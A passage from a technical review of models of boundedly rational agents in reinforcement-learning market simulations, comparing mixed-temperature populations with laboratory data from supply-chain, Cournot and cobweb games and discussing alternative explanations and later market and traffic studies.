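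The example shows that the best response to a flawed player can differ completely from the best response to a rational one, but it relies on a bias towards scissors. Noise alone would not have the same effect, because rock-paper-scissors players with uniform priors choose evenly at every temperature, so a population with mixed temperatures would behave exactly like a rational one. In Garrido-Merchán's game, which has no such bias, the equilibrium policy still earns less than half as much against a random opponent as a policy adapted to that opponent.

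Adding noise after training, like rescaling a single agent's finished policy, leaves the agents with plans that assume no mistakes. This makes a simulation less realistic if real participants adapt to each other's errors. People in their first few rounds may not have adapted yet, so added noise might describe them better. Evans and Ganesh did not test agents with noise added after training, so their results don't show how much adaptation matters.

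The second alternative is to train a separate policy for each agent, with its own λ. These agents do adapt to each other, but 100 agents would need 100 policies and 100 fitted costs, and a new value of λ would require more training. The added computation and overfitting matter most in large populations. They matter little in the supply-chain and Cournot games described below, which have only two or three players.

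The shared policy can interpolate to a new λ within the same population, but applying it to a new population is harder because the best behaviour at λ = 1 depends on everyone else's costs, and the network does not receive μ or σ as inputs. If either changes substantially, the policy needs retraining.

### Fitting the mean and the spread

Evans and Ganesh tried seven values of μ from 0 to 10 and six values of σ/μ from 0 to 1. When σ/μ is 1, about 16 per cent of draws are negative, and the agents with those draws become fully rational.

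A mixed population can produce behaviour that no single temperature can. Suppose half the agents have a temperature of 0.1 and the other half have a temperature of 10. When two actions differ in value by 1, the population picks the better one 76 per cent of the time, as would a uniform population with a temperature of 0.86. When the difference is 10, the mixed population still picks the worse action 13 per cent of the time, but the uniform one does so less than once in 100,000 choices. So if people mostly avoid small mistakes but sometimes make very large ones, a spread of temperatures will fit their behaviour better than a single temperature.

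To check the fit, Evans and Ganesh split each dataset in half, chose the μ and σ with the lowest error on one half, and measured the error on the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure with new splits, five times in all. In every game, the best fit had a nonzero mean cost and a nonzero spread. Both halves came from the same experiment, so the tests do not show whether a fitted distribution would fit data from another market.

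### Tests against laboratory data

The laboratory data came from earlier experiments, mostly with university students. Evans and Ganesh compared their model with the rational equilibrium and with standard reinforcement learning, which used the same algorithm (PPO) without processing costs. The errors on the held-out halves were:

| Game | Participants | Rational equilibrium | Standard reinforcement learning | Mixed processing costs |
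|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Cournot, two firms | 64 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cournot, three firms | 66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb market | 36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the supply-chain game, a supplier has 90 units and two retailers each need 50. The supplier divides its stock in proportion to their orders, so each retailer has a reason to order more than it needs. To receive exactly 50 units, a retailer must order 1.25 times as much as its rival. If both reason this way, their orders rise to the maximum allowed, 100, and each receives 45 units. The participants most often ordered between 60 and 80. The best reply to an order of 70 is about 88, so agents who had adapted to such rivals would order less than the rational 100.

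In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Here each firm chose a whole-number output from 8 to 32. In equilibrium, each firm produces 20 when there are two firms and 15 when there are three. These were the most common choices but made up at most 20 per cent of decisions.

In the cobweb market, producers earn more for accurate price forecasts, but their forecasts also determine supply and therefore the price. If everyone forecasts rationally, prices vary only because of small random shocks. Prices in the experiment had about the same average but varied much more. The population with mixed rationality levels reproduced this extra volatility, which is also common in real markets, and standard reinforcement learning did not. The mixed population improved the error score only slightly, but it explains market-wide volatility that the rational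 model cannot.

### Weak rivals and other explanations

Neither rival had any parameters fitted to human data. The rational equilibrium is also easy to beat on this measure, because it puts nearly all the probability on one action and so has a large error whenever people's choices vary. Suppose the error is the root mean squared difference in frequency across the 25 possible quantities. In the two-firm game, rational play would have an error of at least √(0.8²/25) = 0.16, which matches the table. An agent that chose all 25 quantities equally often would have an error of at most 0.08. Its error would be about 0.04, the same as the fitted model's, if people chose 20 a fifth of the time, 15 and 25 a tenth of the time each, and the other quantities equally often. The fitted model's low error in the two-firm game is therefore weak evidence that mixed temperatures explain the variation.

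Better models for comparison already existed. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran the supply-chain experiment and fitted a quantal response model to the data. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* fitted a learning model to existing Cournot data. Evans and Ganesh's zero-spread setting approximates a quantal response equilibrium, and it never gave the best fit. However, they chose the settings on the training halves, where an extra parameter cannot worsen the fit, and their results table has no held-out error for the best zero-spread population. It is therefore unclear how much mixing skill levels helps.

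A fitted spread of temperatures may not reflect differences between people either. Chen and colleagues found that retailers became more rational as they played more rounds. Overall choice frequencies can't distinguish one person who is careless early and careful later from two people with different fixed temperatures, because both cases produce the same mixture of choices.

Limited strategic reasoning can also explain the supply-chain orders without random errors. A retailer who expects its rival to order the 50 units it needs should order about 63. A retailer who expects an order of 63 should order about 78, and one who expects 78 should order about 98. People who reason one or two steps ahead and then respond exactly would therefore order between 60 and 80. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* builds on this idea and predicts that a retailer's profits first rise and then fall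 as its reasoning becomes more sophisticated.

Other patterns are biases that no temperature can produce alone. In the two-firm Cournot game, many people chose 15 or 25. Against a rival who produces 20, a quantity of 15 earns 15.00 and 16 earns 15.36, so a softmax with a uniform prior always gives 16 the higher probability. If the prior instead gives 15 three times the weight of 16, then 15 becomes about twice as likely as 16 at a temperature of 1. Evans and Ganesh reproduced the peaks with a prior that favours round numbers. They added this prior after seeing the data, so they rightly left it out of the comparison. The method can represent a known bias, but the modeller has to supply it.

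*Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand* (Chen and Zhao, 2015) addresses a similar problem when retailers do not know their demand in advance. To explain systematic errors in the orders, it extends a quantal response model with separate psychological weights for ordering too little and too much. These weights change which order a retailer prefers, while a temperature changes only how consistently the retailer chooses it.

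### A penalty for distant actions

The KL divergence also ignores how close actions are to each other. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, examined a game in which people in groups of four repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to put into a common pool. Each token returned only 0.4 to its contributor, so a player earned the most by keeping everything. Most people changed their contribution by fewer than five tokens from one round to the next.

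Suppose the prior puts all its probability on last round's contribution of 20. The KL divergence is then infinite for a move to 21 or to 0. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, is 1 for the move to 21 and 20 for the move to 0. Evans and colleagues propose using this distance as the processing cost and illustrate the idea with recorded human choices, but they do not train agents with it.

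This cost discourages players from changing their behaviour, but it doesn't add randomness. With a prior fixed at 20, the expected reward minus the cost is linear in the action probabilities, so the best policy is deterministic. Each token withheld gains 0.6, so a player who considers only the current round drops straight to zero if λ is below 0.6 and stays at 20 if it is above. Squaring the distance makes the change gradual, at 0.3/λ tokens per round, but the policy remains deterministic. A model of both habits and random errors would also need an entropy term.

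### Later simulations of markets and traffic

*Emergence from Emergence* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2025) applies the shared-policy design to a simulated stock market. The network's inputs include each trader's risk aversion, discount factor and degree of ignorance about the stock's true value, but not a temperature. The researchers fitted the spread of these traits to detailed Japanese trading data. The distance between simulated and real price changes was 0.037 with mixed traits and 0.140 when every trader had the average traits.

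They also tested hiding one trait from the network while keeping the population mixed, which Quantal Adversarial RL did not do. Averaged over five runs, hiding the discount factor lowered the traders' total utility from 1,017 to 607, and hiding risk aversion lowered it to 799. This is direct evidence that conditioning on an agent's traits improves a shared policy, though it doesn't establish the same for temperature.

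Their later *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) compares two populations with the same range of risk aversion, one with a bell-shaped distribution and one with a uniform distribution. Orders changed smoothly with risk aversion in the first population, but in the second, traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at a particular level. The same level of risk aversion led to different behaviour in different populations. The researchers trained a new policy for each candidate distribution, so calibration still required repeated training even though traders shared one network.

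Pham and colleagues simulated traffic in which drivers had different inverse temperatures, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. The simulation scored 0.863 on a driving benchmark, compared with 0.847 when every driver had an inverse temperature of 8. The gain is small, and the manuscript still contains placeholder citations, so the result adds only modest support.

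Their method does not condition on temperature, so to fit one shared level to human driving, they solved the game again for each of seven candidate levels, which took 56 GPU-hours. A conditioned network could replace those runs if it were trained on populations in which all drivers share the same temperature. The best-fitting inverse temperature was about 9.1 for merging onto a highway and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic. Either drivers choose less consistently when turning left, or the assumed rewards describe that manoeuvre less well. Either way, a simulation that gives each driver one fixed temperature would not reproduce this difference.
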